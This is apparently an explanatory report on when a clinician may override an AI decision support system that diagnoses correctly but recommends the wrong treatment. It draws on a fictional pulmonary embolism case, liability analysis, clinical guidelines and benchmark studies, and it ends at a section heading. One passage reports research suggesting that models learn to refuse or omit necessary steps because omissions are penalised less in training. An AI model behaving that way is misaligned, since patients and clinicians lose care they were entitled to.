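# When the AI diagnosis is right but the treatment is wrong: when a clinician is justified in overriding the system

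## What is the case, and what does it mean to override a system?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment recommendation for a particular patient. *The Strange Case of Dr. Watson* (Lagioia and Contissa, 2020), an article on legal liability, describes one of the first, MYCIN, a Stanford University program that identified the bacteria causing a blood infection and then recommended treatment. MYCIN followed rules that experts had written. Newer systems find their own patterns in large bodies of medical data, but they can still recommend treatment as well as diagnose. IBM's Watson, the article's main example, ranked the possible diagnoses, gave each a confidence score and attached a treatment plan.

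Other products either diagnose or recommend treatment, but not both. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives an example of each. One program turns a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values into a list of likely diseases. Another drafts a treatment plan, including drugs, for people already diagnosed with cognitive impairment. In both examples, the FDA expects a health professional to review, revise and finalise the output, so a doctor who changes the plan is using the software as expected. However, the guidance is not binding, and its purpose is to explain which programs the FDA regulates as medical devices.

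A diagnosis identifies what is wrong with the patient, and it can be correct or incorrect. A treatment recommendation depends not only on a correct diagnosis but also on the drug's likely benefit, its likely harm given the patient's age and other illnesses, the alternatives, and the patient's wishes. Two patients with the same disease can therefore lie on opposite sides of the treatment threshold, the point at which a treatment's expected benefit equals its expected harm. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) regard accuracy as a usable measure for diagnoses but a poorer one for treatment advice, where they prefer to speak of a system's "performance".

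### The lung clot case

The case comes from the same article and was drafted with help from clinical experts. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, usually after travelling from the legs. This one is small and "subsegmental", meaning it sits in one of the smallest branches that a scan can routinely show.

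Untreated acute pulmonary embolism kills up to 30 percent of patients. The usual treatment is anticoagulants such as heparin, which keep a clot from growing and new ones from forming. They also make bleeding more likely, and this patient has bled before.

The hospital in the story uses a fictional system called PE-TER. Pozzi and colleagues knew of no existing product that recommends treatment once a doctor has diagnosed an embolism. They stipulate that PE-TER has been in routine use for more than five years and that its treatment advice is about as good as that of human clinicians. It can recommend a full dose of anticoagulant, a short course with a lower bleeding risk, clot-dissolving drugs, or no drug and close monitoring. For this patient it recommends the full dose, because comparable patients in its data did best on it. Nobody disputes that the patient has a clot, but the treating doctor,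 an experienced clinician named Parker, would rather give no drug and monitor closely. The patient is stable and responsive, and worries about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

Pozzi and colleagues leave open who is right, and the medical literature does not settle the question. *Imaging Pulmonary Embolism in the Era of Subsegmental Clots* (R V, Machur and colleagues, 2026) found no randomised trial showing whether patients with an isolated clot of this kind need anticoagulation, though most of them receive it. In observational data, the risk of another clot within 90 days is about 0.8 percent for low-risk patients on treatment. The rate of major bleeding is up to about 5 percent in some groups of patients on anticoagulants.

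Doctors lack a firm figure for similar patients who go without the drug. *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome* (Craciun, Avram and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that gives the closest figure. Among 266 patients whose doctors withheld anticoagulation, 3.1 percent had another clot within 90 days, a higher rate than anticipated. These percentages come from different groups of patients, and a clot and a bleed are not equal harms, so comparing the numbers decides little.

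Craciun and colleagues conclude that monitoring is defensible only when an expert reader has confirmed a single clot, ultrasound shows no clot in the upper veins of either leg, the patient has adequate heart and lung reserve and no active cancer or other lasting risk factor, and follow-up is assured. It is unclear whether Dr. Parker's patient meets these conditions, because the published case includes no leg ultrasound.

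Professional bodies also differ. *Characteristics, management, and outcomes of segmental and subsegmental pulmonary embolism* contrasts two guidelines. The 2019 European cardiology guideline generally supports anticoagulation for a confirmed clot but acknowledges uncertainty about the smallest ones, while the 2021 guideline of the American College of Chest Physicians recommends monitoring for carefully selected low-risk patients. Researchers have set up a placebo-controlled trial to compare the two approaches. Santé.fr's public listing, *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation for Low-risk Patients with Isolated Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*, gives 30 March 2026 as the end of recruitment in France.

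Competent doctors could therefore defend either course. Where the question requires the treatment to be wrong, this report assumes that the full dose would do this patient more harm than good. Nothing in the original case supports this added assumption.

### What counts as an override

An override is a clinician's decision not to follow some or all of a system's recommendation. The EU's AI Act uses the word in much the same sense when it requires, in a passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Dr. Parker's choice is a partial override because she accepts the diagnosis but declines or changes the treatment. A partial override can still have high stakes, since her treatment decision determines what medication the patient takes.

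Pozzi and colleagues would define an override differently. They imagine that PE-TER's advice prompts Dr. Parker to think again, and that she settles on a short course of anticoagulant, somewhere between monitoring and the full dose. In their view she has not overruled the system, because she took its advice into account and would otherwise have given no drug. That describes her reasoning fairly, but the definition used here is based on the order she signs, and the system did not recommend a short course. Her order is therefore also a partial override, and she needs reasons for it just as she would for giving nothing.

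Clinicians can override a system too rarely or too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the user follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt appeared. Urgent settings such as emergency departments make the bias worse because they leave little time to consider other information. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a system after seeing it make a mistake, even when it remains the better guide.

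### Four combinations when the diagnosis is correct

Lagioia and Contissa ask who is liable when a patient dies after a misdiagnosis or improper treatment involving a system such as Watson. They distinguish four combinations in which the diagnosis is correct.

- The treatment is right and the clinician follows it. They call this "relatively unproblematic", since nobody disagrees and nothing has failed at this stage.
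- The treatment is right and the clinician declines it. Any failure then lies in the clinician's decision. If the system held the authority to decide, declining would breach a duty to follow its advice. Lagioia and Contissa reject that premise. They think that clinician and system should share the authority, and they tie the clinician's liability to negligence or malpractice.
- The treatment is wrong and the clinician follows it. The manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. Whether the physician is liable merely for having followed the advice is, they think, doubtful, but they allow exceptions.
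- The treatment is wrong and the clinician declines it. This, too, they call "relatively unproblematic". If the patient comes to harm, the clinician is liable only for negligence or malpractice of her own.

They spend only two sentences on the case where the clinician declines a wrong treatment, and they call it "unproblematic", which is an odd word when doctor and system disagree. A parallel passage on wrong diagnoses makes the meaning clearer. It acknowledges the conflict but sees no difficulty, because any bad outcome could come only from the clinician's own conduct. "Unproblematic" therefore refers to who is liable. A doctor who rightly declines the full dose but then forgets to monitor the patient has still treated that patient badly, even if the case is unproblematic in this sense.

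A physician who follows wrong advice from a system may be liable if she had "good evidence contradicting the advice of the system" or "evidence-based reasons for not trusting such advice", for instance because of "wrong results in similar previous cases". Otherwise, the principle of legitimate expectation, that a person may rely on a certified system to perform its assigned task, can protect her from liability.

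Contrary evidence is evidence that the recommended treatment is wrong for this patient. Lagioia and Contissa give the example of a system that fails to detect a pregnancy and recommends a drug that can harm the foetus. A doctor who knows of the pregnancy has contrary evidence. Evidence of unreliability shows that the system's advice deserves less trust in this kind of case. A doctor might have it without knowing anything unusual about the patient, for example because the system gave wrong results in similar earlier cases.

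The claim behind these exceptions is that a physician who has either kind of evidence and follows the wrong advice anyway may be liable. At most, this creates a duty to decline the advice when the evidence is there. It leaves open whether a physician may also decline without such evidence. In the same way, a rule that pilots must turn back if an engine fails does not forbid them to turn back for other reasons.

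There are also many cases in which a doctor has no duty to follow the system's recommendation or to decline it, and may reasonably do either. The lung clot case seems to be one of them, because the guidelines are divided. A doctor may also have a reason to decline even when the drug is medically sound and the system has an excellent record, for example when a patient who understands the risks refuses the drug.

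Lagioia and Contissa's own text supports the same conclusion. Earlier in the article, they say that physicians may choose their own diagnosis over those Watson offers when, "for example", they know of circumstances that the system has missed or ignored, such as a medical condition or the patient's values, and also when they have evidence of errors by the system. These grounds resemble the exceptions for followed advice, but the list is open and includes the patient's values. A doctor who has no contrary evidence, no evidence of unreliability and no refusal from the patient still owes some account of why she declined the advice, but she has not failed a test that Lagioia and Contissa set.

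### Correct overrides and justified overrides

The four combinations sort cases by facts the clinician does not have. When Dr. Parker decides, she knows that she accepts the diagnosis and is inclined to decline the treatment, but not whether the treatment is right. She therefore cannot defend her decision by saying that the advice was wrong.

An override is correct if the advice was in fact wrong for the patient, and justified if good reasons available at the time supported it, whatever the outcome. The examples in the table are invented variations on the lung clot case.

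| | The full dose was wrong for the patient | The full dose was right for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor had good reasons | Correct and justified. Dr. Parker weighs the earlier bleeding, has an expert confirm a single clot, finds no clot in the legs and arranges follow-up. The full dose would have caused a serious bleed. | Justified but incorrect. Dr. Parker takes the same steps for the same reasons. The patient has a clotting disorder that nobody had cause to suspect, and a larger clot follows that the full dose would have prevented. |
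| The doctor had no good reasons | Correct but unjustified. A doctor declines because she dislikes the software, and never opens the patient's record. The full dose would have caused a serious bleed. | Incorrect and unjustified. A doctor ignores all of the system's advice after one unrelated mistake. The patient has active cancer and several clots, and a larger clot follows that the full dose would have prevented. |

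A hospital that looked only at whether the advice had been wrong would commend the doctor who never opened the record and criticise the one whose patient had a hidden clotting disorder. But the first doctor was lucky, and overriding the system without reading the record could harm her next patient. The second did what a careful clinician should do, even though her patient fared worse for it.

Doctors face the same uncertainty when they follow a system. Pozzi and colleagues object to rules that require a justification only when the doctor and the system disagree, since nobody knows beforehand which is right, and both may be wrong.

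People can judge the diagnosis right and the treatment wrong only afterwards, and sometimes not even then. The diagnosis in this case is less certain than it sounds. R V and colleagues report that radiologists often disagree about subsegmental clots and that a second reading frequently changes the classification. Blurring from the patient's movement can also make a reader see a clot where there is none. PE-TER and Dr. Parker could therefore both identify a clot that does not exist.

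The treatment is harder still to judge, because doctors see only the result of the course they chose. Suppose Dr. Parker monitors the patient, who is well 90 days later. In the study of 266 untreated patients, about 97 in 100 had no further clot in that time, so a good result was likely even if the full dose would have been the better choice. The patient's good health also does not show whether the drug would have caused a bleed. If the patient had a new clot instead, doctors would still not know whether the full dose would have prevented it, or whether the drug would have caused a bleed that did more damage.

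## How can the diagnosis be right and the treatment wrong?

A diagnosis concerns the patient's present condition, while a treatment recommendation requires comparing what would happen under each option. For Dr. Parker's patient, the options are the full dose, a short course, and monitoring alone.

Decision theorists compare options by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it is, then adding up the results for each option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full dose leaves a 1 percent chance of another clot and a 5 percent chance of a serious bleed, while monitoring leaves a 3 percent chance of a clot and a 1 percent chance of a bleed. If the patient thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, the full dose carries 1 + 5 = 6 units of expected harm and monitoring carries 3 + 1 = 4, so monitoring is better. If the patient thinks a clot is three times as bad as a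 bleed, the totals become (3 × 1) + 5 = 8 and (3 × 3) + 1 = 10, so the full dose is better, even though the diagnosis and the probabilities haven't changed.

Developers also have poorer data on treatment. They can train a system on scans that radiologists have labelled "clot" or "no clot", but nobody can label a patient's record with what would have happened if the patient had taken a different drug. Experts may also disagree about the correct treatment. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), a study of Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE, notes that there is often no single best management plan.

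### A missing fact

The simplest case of a right diagnosis with a wrong treatment is the undetected pregnancy that Lagioia and Contissa describe. Suppose a woman has a urinary infection. Pregnancy would not change that diagnosis, but it would rule out some antibiotics a doctor might otherwise prescribe.

Lagioia and Contissa separate two ways in which a system can lack such a fact. The record may be incomplete because someone failed to enter something or a test malfunctioned, or the system may fail to retrieve a fact that is in the record. A better search would fix only the second problem. They also raise the possibility of alerting the doctor when critical information is unavailable or unreadable. That would help with an empty pregnancy field, but not with a fact the designers never made a field for.

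A system can also fail to prompt the clinician for the fact. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where staff could consult a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one consultation, a 28-year-old woman had pain in the lower right abdomen, and the tool's advice left out a pregnancy test. The reviewers counted this as a gap in diagnostic reasoning, since a pregnancy outside the womb can cause such pain. Missing a pregnancy could also make a prescription unsafe, even if the pain had another cause.

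A model can also use the key evidence in a patient's record and still choose the wrong treatment. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 language models on the records of patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. They scored separately whether a model used the key evidence in the record and whether it made an appropriate decision. At the treatment stage, the medical model Baichuan-M2-32B scored 90.6 out of 100 for using the evidence and 69.3 for its decisions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 82.6 and 94.3. So when a system's answer mentions a patient's kidney disease, the doctor cannot assume that the disease influenced the recommended dose.

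### Guidelines from another time or place

Treatment advice goes out of date faster than the description of a disease. For the same clot in Dr. Parker's patient, a system built on the 2019 European guideline would tend to recommend anticoagulation, while one built on the 2021 American guideline would be more likely to recommend monitoring.

Language models have a related problem because their training data stop at some date. They have no access to a guideline published after that date unless someone supplies the text. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a version of AMIE in a Boston clinic between April and November 2025, using an underlying model with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025.

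Whether a reading is abnormal can also depend on where the patient is. The Kenyan tool flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, but the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is thinner and that reading is normal. A clinician who acted on the flag might have ordered oxygen or a referral that the patient did not need.

Even a current, local guideline describes typical patients. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a language model's advice on breathing support in 20 cases. They found 95 percent of the recommendations consistent with European guidelines but agreed with only 65 percent of the recommendations. The model left out clinically important information in six cases, and its explanation contained clinically significant errors in three.

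Twenty cases is a small sample, but the Kenyan review supports the same conclusion. Agweyu and colleagues report that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses were wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines, and that 115 contained actively harmful recommendations. Only 14 responses departed from the guidelines, so a check against them would have passed at least 101 of the harmful responses.

### The wrong dose or combination

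A drug can be right for the disease but given at the wrong dose, or unsafe with the patient's other conditions or medicines. Dr. Parker's patient has chronic kidney disease. The kidneys clear some forms of heparin from the blood, so a standard dose can build up and cause bleeding. If the patient also took ibuprofen for sore joints, the risk of bleeding would rise further, but neither the ibuprofen nor the kidney disease would change what the scan shows.

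Early language models were poor at planning drug treatment. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, critical care clinicians wrote eight intensive care cases and asked four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for an optimised list of drugs. Seven clinicians reviewed the lists and found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 medication errors per list, depending on the model, and life-threatening recommendations in 16.3 to 57.1 percent of the lists. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. In the Kenyan review, whose model was about a year newer, 54 of the 115 harmful responses recommended an inappropriate medication and only 6 recommended an incorrect or unsafe dose.

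The best-known example of a dangerous combination comes from Watson for Oncology, the cancer version of IBM's Watson. In July 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. In one case, the system recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carried a warning about severe or fatal haemorrhage. The cancer diagnosis was not in dispute, but the bleeding should have ruled out the drug.

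Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer hospital that helped IBM train the system, told reporters it believed the recommendation came from system testing, not the care of a real patient. The case is therefore evidence of a fault in the software, not of harm to a patient, although people often retell it as though a doctor had received the advice for a man on the ward.

Doctors had also invented most of the patients in the training cases. According to STAT's account of the documents, the recommendations reflected the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer. Invented patients can help teach a system the standard choices, but they have only the complications their inventors thought of. Training on them also spreads one hospital's habits to every hospital that buys the product.

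### Learning from patients whom doctors treated differently

Real records have a different flaw. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes an algorithm that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia and classed those with asthma as low-risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals routinely sent these patients to intensive care, where continuous treatment improved their chances. The algorithm linked the good results in their records to the asthma.

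Suppose, for example, that 10 percent of pneumonia patients without asthma die on an ordinary ward. All the patients with asthma go to intensive care, and 5 percent of them die. Without intensive care, 20 percent would have died. The algorithm's data include the 10 percent and 5 percent death rates but not the 20 percent, because no patient with asthma stayed on the ward. If the hospital uses the risk score to decide who needs intensive care, it will keep the patients with asthma on the ward, and their death rate will rise from 5 to 20 percent.

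Holm and colleagues call the calculation fundamentally flawed, but it would be more exact to say that a sound prediction was misused. As long as the hospital goes on treating patients as before, those with asthma will die less often than those without it. The prediction fails when someone uses it to justify changing the care that made it true. The diagnosis of pneumonia remains correct even then.

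Statisticians call this confounding by indication, which means that the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. It can make risks look smaller or larger than they are. Intensive care made asthma look harmless, and a drug that doctors reserve for the sickest patients can look deadly. More records from the same hospitals would not help, because they would repeat the pattern. Developers need to know why each patient received the treatment, or they need a trial that assigns treatments at random.

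The "AI Clinician" for sepsis shows how hard it is for a system to recommend the right doses. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, tried to work out the best doses from the records of past patients in American intensive care units.

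They used reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the series of actions that earns the highest reward. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states. They also grouped the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, giving 25 combinations. The program received a reward when a patient survived and a penalty when a patient died. From what had happened to past patients in each state, it estimated which combination was most likely to end in survival. On a separate set of records, deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the program would have chosen. Holm and colleagues cite the study as showing that the program's treatment was, on average, reliably better than that of human clinicians.

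That goes further than the method allows, since no patient in the study received a dose because the program recommended it. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) uses sepsis to explain what can go wrong. One problem is that doctors act on information missing from the record, such as how a patient looks. If they give unusual doses mainly to patients who are doing badly, those patients will die more often, and the unusual doses will seem to be the cause.

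Researchers also have few patients on whom to test a new policy. They learn most from patients whose doctors made the same choice as the program in every block. If doctor and program agree in half of the blocks, only about one patient in a thousand will match over ten blocks in a row. A database of many thousands of patients can therefore leave researchers with only a handful for judging how well the program's full course of treatment works.

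These objections mean that we cannot tell from the records whether the recommended doses were right or wrong, even though every patient in the records had sepsis.

### A goal the patient does not share

Sometimes the system is right about the disease and the likely effects of each treatment, but recommends a plan that does not fit what the patient wants. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tests two language models that a hospital can run on its own computers. A tumour board is a meeting where specialists agree on a plan for each cancer patient. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, never recommended palliative treatment, which aims at comfort rather than cure, and proposed further examinations instead. For someone who wants to spend their remaining weeks at home, another scan is the wrong plan even if the diagnosis is correct. The model is small, and larger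 ones may do better.

A system can also give a patient's wishes too much weight. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who wanted to continue nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack the cancer, after a severe reaction to an infusion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and recommended another infusion at a slower rate with protective drugs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The paper presents GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one. Her wish to continue was a reason to look for a safe way to do so, but it did not reduce the risk of another infusion.

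### An omitted step

A plan can include the right drug and still be unsafe because it leaves something out. If a system advised monitoring Dr. Parker's patient but left out a leg ultrasound and a follow-up appointment, its advice would resemble an approach some guidelines allow, but would lack the conditions that make that approach defensible.

Language models often reach the right diagnosis without doing all the work that should accompany it. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians. Each model had to question a virtual patient, order the necessary tests and record a diagnosis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7 percent of the cases correctly but completed all the required actions in only 44.1 percent. It met every requirement, including asking all the questions that the clinicians considered essential, in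 29.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra diagnosed 87.4 percent correctly and met every requirement in 24.3 percent. The standard is strict, because a model fails the whole case if it omits one essential question, and the test does not score the choice of treatment. But a model that skips a question about the patient's history may lack a fact on which the treatment depends.

Wu and colleagues measured the possible harm more directly. They took 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice electronically, and altered the details to protect the patients' identity. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. This let the researchers count both errors of commission, where a model recommended a harmful action, and errors of omission, where it left out a necessary one.

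The researchers tested the main group of recent systems in 2026. A doctor who followed the advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than following even the worst system.

Some of these omissions may be less serious than they appear from the figures, for two reasons that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The automatic grader was strict and often marked a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the missing items also concerned counselling or follow-up, which a working doctor might add without thinking.

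*IatroBench* (2026), another test of harmful omissions, offers a possible explanation for some of them. Developers train models partly by penalising dangerous answers. If they penalise dangerous omissions much less, a model does better in training by refusing or by leaving things out. This explains refusals better than it explains a missing blood test, which may be an oversight.

Omissions also complicate the idea of an override, because there is no recommendation to decline. A doctor who sees a full dose of heparin recommended on the screen can decline it, but she will notice that an ultrasound is missing only if she already knows what the plan should contain.

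### Do current systems still treat worse than they diagnose?

The gap between diagnostic and treatment performance has narrowed for the strongest language models and has almost disappeared on some tests. As recently as 2025, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* noted that language models had generally done worse on management than on diagnosis relative to humans. But in that study's simulated visits, AMIE's management plans were no worse than those of primary care doctors.

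*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases, releasing the information in stages. The models generally scored higher on the final diagnosis and on management than on the earlier steps of listing possible diseases and choosing tests. According to the hospital group Mass General Brigham's announcement of the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time when they had all the relevant information, but every model failed more than 80 percent of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diseases. The models were therefore weakest at the open-ended start of a case, not at treatment. However, the researchers gave the models the correct information for each new stage even if they had failed the one before, which would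 not happen with a real patient.

The throat cancer test gives the closest comparison. Zhang and colleagues used the records of 405 patients from two Chinese cancer centres and gave each model only the information available at the time of the decision. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 94.7 on diagnostic decisions and 94.3 on treatment decisions. Weaker models still showed a gap, and the lowest scores were 56.8 on diagnosis and 32.4 on treatment.

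Treatment answers also included unsafe details despite good average scores. For the median model, 37.6 percent of treatment answers broke at least one safety requirement, compared with 22.1 percent of diagnosis answers. Part of that difference may exist because a treatment plan contains more things that can go wrong.

All the models had trouble with staging, the step between diagnosis and treatment that establishes how far a cancer has spread. None scored above 56.0 on it. Doctors choose treatment based on the stage, so a system could name the cancer correctly, place it at the wrong stage and recommend a treatment that would suit a different patient. Zhang and colleagues scored each phase separately, so their treatment scores may not capture such errors.

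The evidence from a working clinic is more encouraging. Brodeur and colleagues had 100 patients chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. Three clinicians later rated AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans for 98 of the patients, without knowing which was which. The ratings showed no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases, and its first choice was right in 56 percent. With 98 patients, the study could have missed a modest difference in safety, and it excluded pregnant patients, for whom the choice of drug is often harder.

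*ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still finds a wide gap between diagnosis and management. The study turned 3,509 real hospital admissions into a series of decisions and had seven models act as the doctor in charge. The models had to ask for information before choosing diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1, rewarding right items and penalising wrong ones. The result was 0.51 for diagnoses and 0.17 for management.

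The scoring exaggerates the difference because it treated the hospital doctors' decisions as the right answers. A model that chose a different but equally good drug lost marks, and one that stopped a drug when the doctors had adjusted the dose received no marks for that decision. Since competent doctors often disagree about treatment, some of the choices marked wrong were probably reasonable. But nobody has shown that this accounts for the whole gap.

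The most important number here is how often the same patient receives a right diagnosis and a wrong treatment, and none of these averages gives it. A system that gets 90 percent of diagnoses and 90 percent of treatments right could make all its mistakes on the same patients, in which case every patient it diagnosed correctly would also get the right treatment.

Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) report such a count in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*. They tested Doctorina, a medical chatbot, on 150 invented primary care cases in Polish and compared it with eight physicians and four general language models. Physician reviewers rated each proposed treatment on a five-point scale from excellent to very poor.

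| | First-choice diagnosis correct | Treatment poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 20.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 26.3% |

In 23 cases, nearly one in five of those it diagnosed correctly, Doctorina received a rating below "good" for its tests, its treatment or both. These cases include average plans as well as harmful ones. In 14 other cases, its first diagnosis was wrong but its tests and treatment both received good or excellent ratings. Across all six groups, a correct diagnosis correlated weakly with a better treatment score (between 0.09 and 0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so it is only a slight reason to trust the treatment that comes with it.

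Most of the authors work for the company behind Doctorina, and invented cases are tidier than real ones, so the product's lead over the physicians needs confirmation. But in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, clinicians also received lower ratings than the language models for following guidelines, for including critical information and for avoiding harm. A clinician may be right that a recommended treatment is wrong and still replace it with something worse.

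## When does evidence about the patient justify declining the treatment?

Dr. Parker declines the full dose mainly because her patient has bled before. How much this evidence counts against the dose depends on how strongly a previous bleed predicts harm from the drug and on whether PE-TER already accounted for it. If the system never received the fact, its advice suits a different kind of patient. If it received the fact and weighed it properly, the advice already reflects the risk of bleeding, and a doctor who adjusts for that risk again counts it twice.

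The published case leaves this unclear. Pozzi and colleagues describe PE-TER as able to adjust its advice for patients at high risk of bleeding, but they also suggest that it may rely mainly on the scan. In one passage they call the patient "otherwise healthy" and have PE-TER compare the patient with other healthy people, who did best on the full dose. That description hardly fits this patient, so if PE-TER did make that comparison, the healthy people's good results are weak evidence about this case.

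### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for departing from a formula in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula, even if it usually predicts better than people do.

The example works because a broken leg is easy to verify, nearly rules out the trip, and is too rare for the formula's data to cover. A few medical facts are like this. If a patient starts vomiting blood ten minutes after PE-TER recommends the full dose, the doctor can decline it without asking about the system's success rate. An old bleed is different because it is fairly common among older patients, raises the risk of another bleed without making one likely, and is easy for developers to include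 in a model. Dr. Parker therefore has to weigh it against the drug's benefit.

Meehl also warned that people see too many broken legs. Suppose a system recommends the right treatment for 90 out of 100 patients. A doctor sees a fact about the patient that seems decisive in 8 of the 10 cases where the system is wrong, but also in 20 of the 90 where it is right. If she overrides the system all 28 times, 22 patients get the wrong treatment instead of 10. She does better than the system only if she overrides fewer than 8 correct recommendations. The example assumes that her own plan is right whenever the system's is wrong, which is generous, since reviewers in the Polish test of Doctorina rated about a quarter of the physicians' treatments poor or very poor.

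To justify declining the treatment, a doctor needs a particular fact that puts her patient in a different group from the patients the recommendation is based on. It isn't enough that her patient is an individual and not an average, because that is true of every patient and would justify overriding every recommendation. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, argued that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, accept that nobody can know an individual patient's risk, but they see no better way to estimate it than from groups of similar patients.

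She also needs to look for facts that favour the treatment. In *Preferences Among Expert Physicians in Areas of Uncertainty in Venous Thromboembolism Management*, a survey of clot specialists, 78 percent considered full treatment doses of injected anticoagulant appropriate for patients with a subsegmental clot and moderately low blood oxygen. The paper also argues for treating patients who have cancer, an earlier clot or a clot in the leg. Any of these findings would count against Dr. Parker's plan, and she will miss them if she reads the record only for reasons to decline.

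### Contraindications and test results

The strongest contrary evidence is a contraindication, a fact about the patient that makes a treatment dangerous. The *2026 Acute Pulmonary Embolism Guideline* (Creager, 2026) recommends starting an anticoagulant in acute pulmonary embolism unless the patient has an absolute contraindication. Ongoing heavy bleeding is the obvious example. A relative contraindication, such as most old bleeds, raises the risk, but the clinician may still judge the treatment worthwhile.

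A doctor should decline a treatment when the patient has an absolute contraindication to it, whether or not the system had that information. Either the recommendation was based on incomplete data or the software was at fault, as when Watson for Oncology recommended bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding. The doctor should first check that the contraindication is real, because an "allergy" in a patient's record sometimes turns out to be an upset stomach.

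A contraindication often rules out one drug rather than the whole treatment. According to Creager, warfarin and the newer anticoagulant tablets may cause miscarriage or harm the foetus, but heparin does not cross the placenta. A doctor who declines the tablets for a pregnant woman with a lung clot should therefore usually give heparin. For patients who cannot take any anticoagulant, doctors can place a removable filter in the large vein that carries blood up from the legs. Filters roughly halve the risk of another lung clot, but they raise the risk of a leg clot by about 70 percent and do not reduce deaths.

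A test result can be almost as strong. Dr. Parker's patient has chronic kidney disease, but the published case does not give its stage, and the stage matters. In mild to moderate disease, trials show that the newer tablets cause less major bleeding than warfarin and similar drugs. Those trials excluded patients with severe disease, so the guideline says the best choice of tablet for these patients is uncertain. It also says that measuring the effect of injected heparin in their blood and adjusting the dose is reasonable. A bad kidney result is a good reason to question a standard dose, but a weaker reason to give nothing. Creager also notes that kidney disease raises the risk of clots as well as bleeding.

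Laboratory results are among the facts a system is most likely to have, so the doctor should check how recent the system's result is. If the patient's blood count has dropped since the morning and PE-TER used the morning's count, the doctor has new evidence of possible bleeding.

### Trials, guidelines and the bedside

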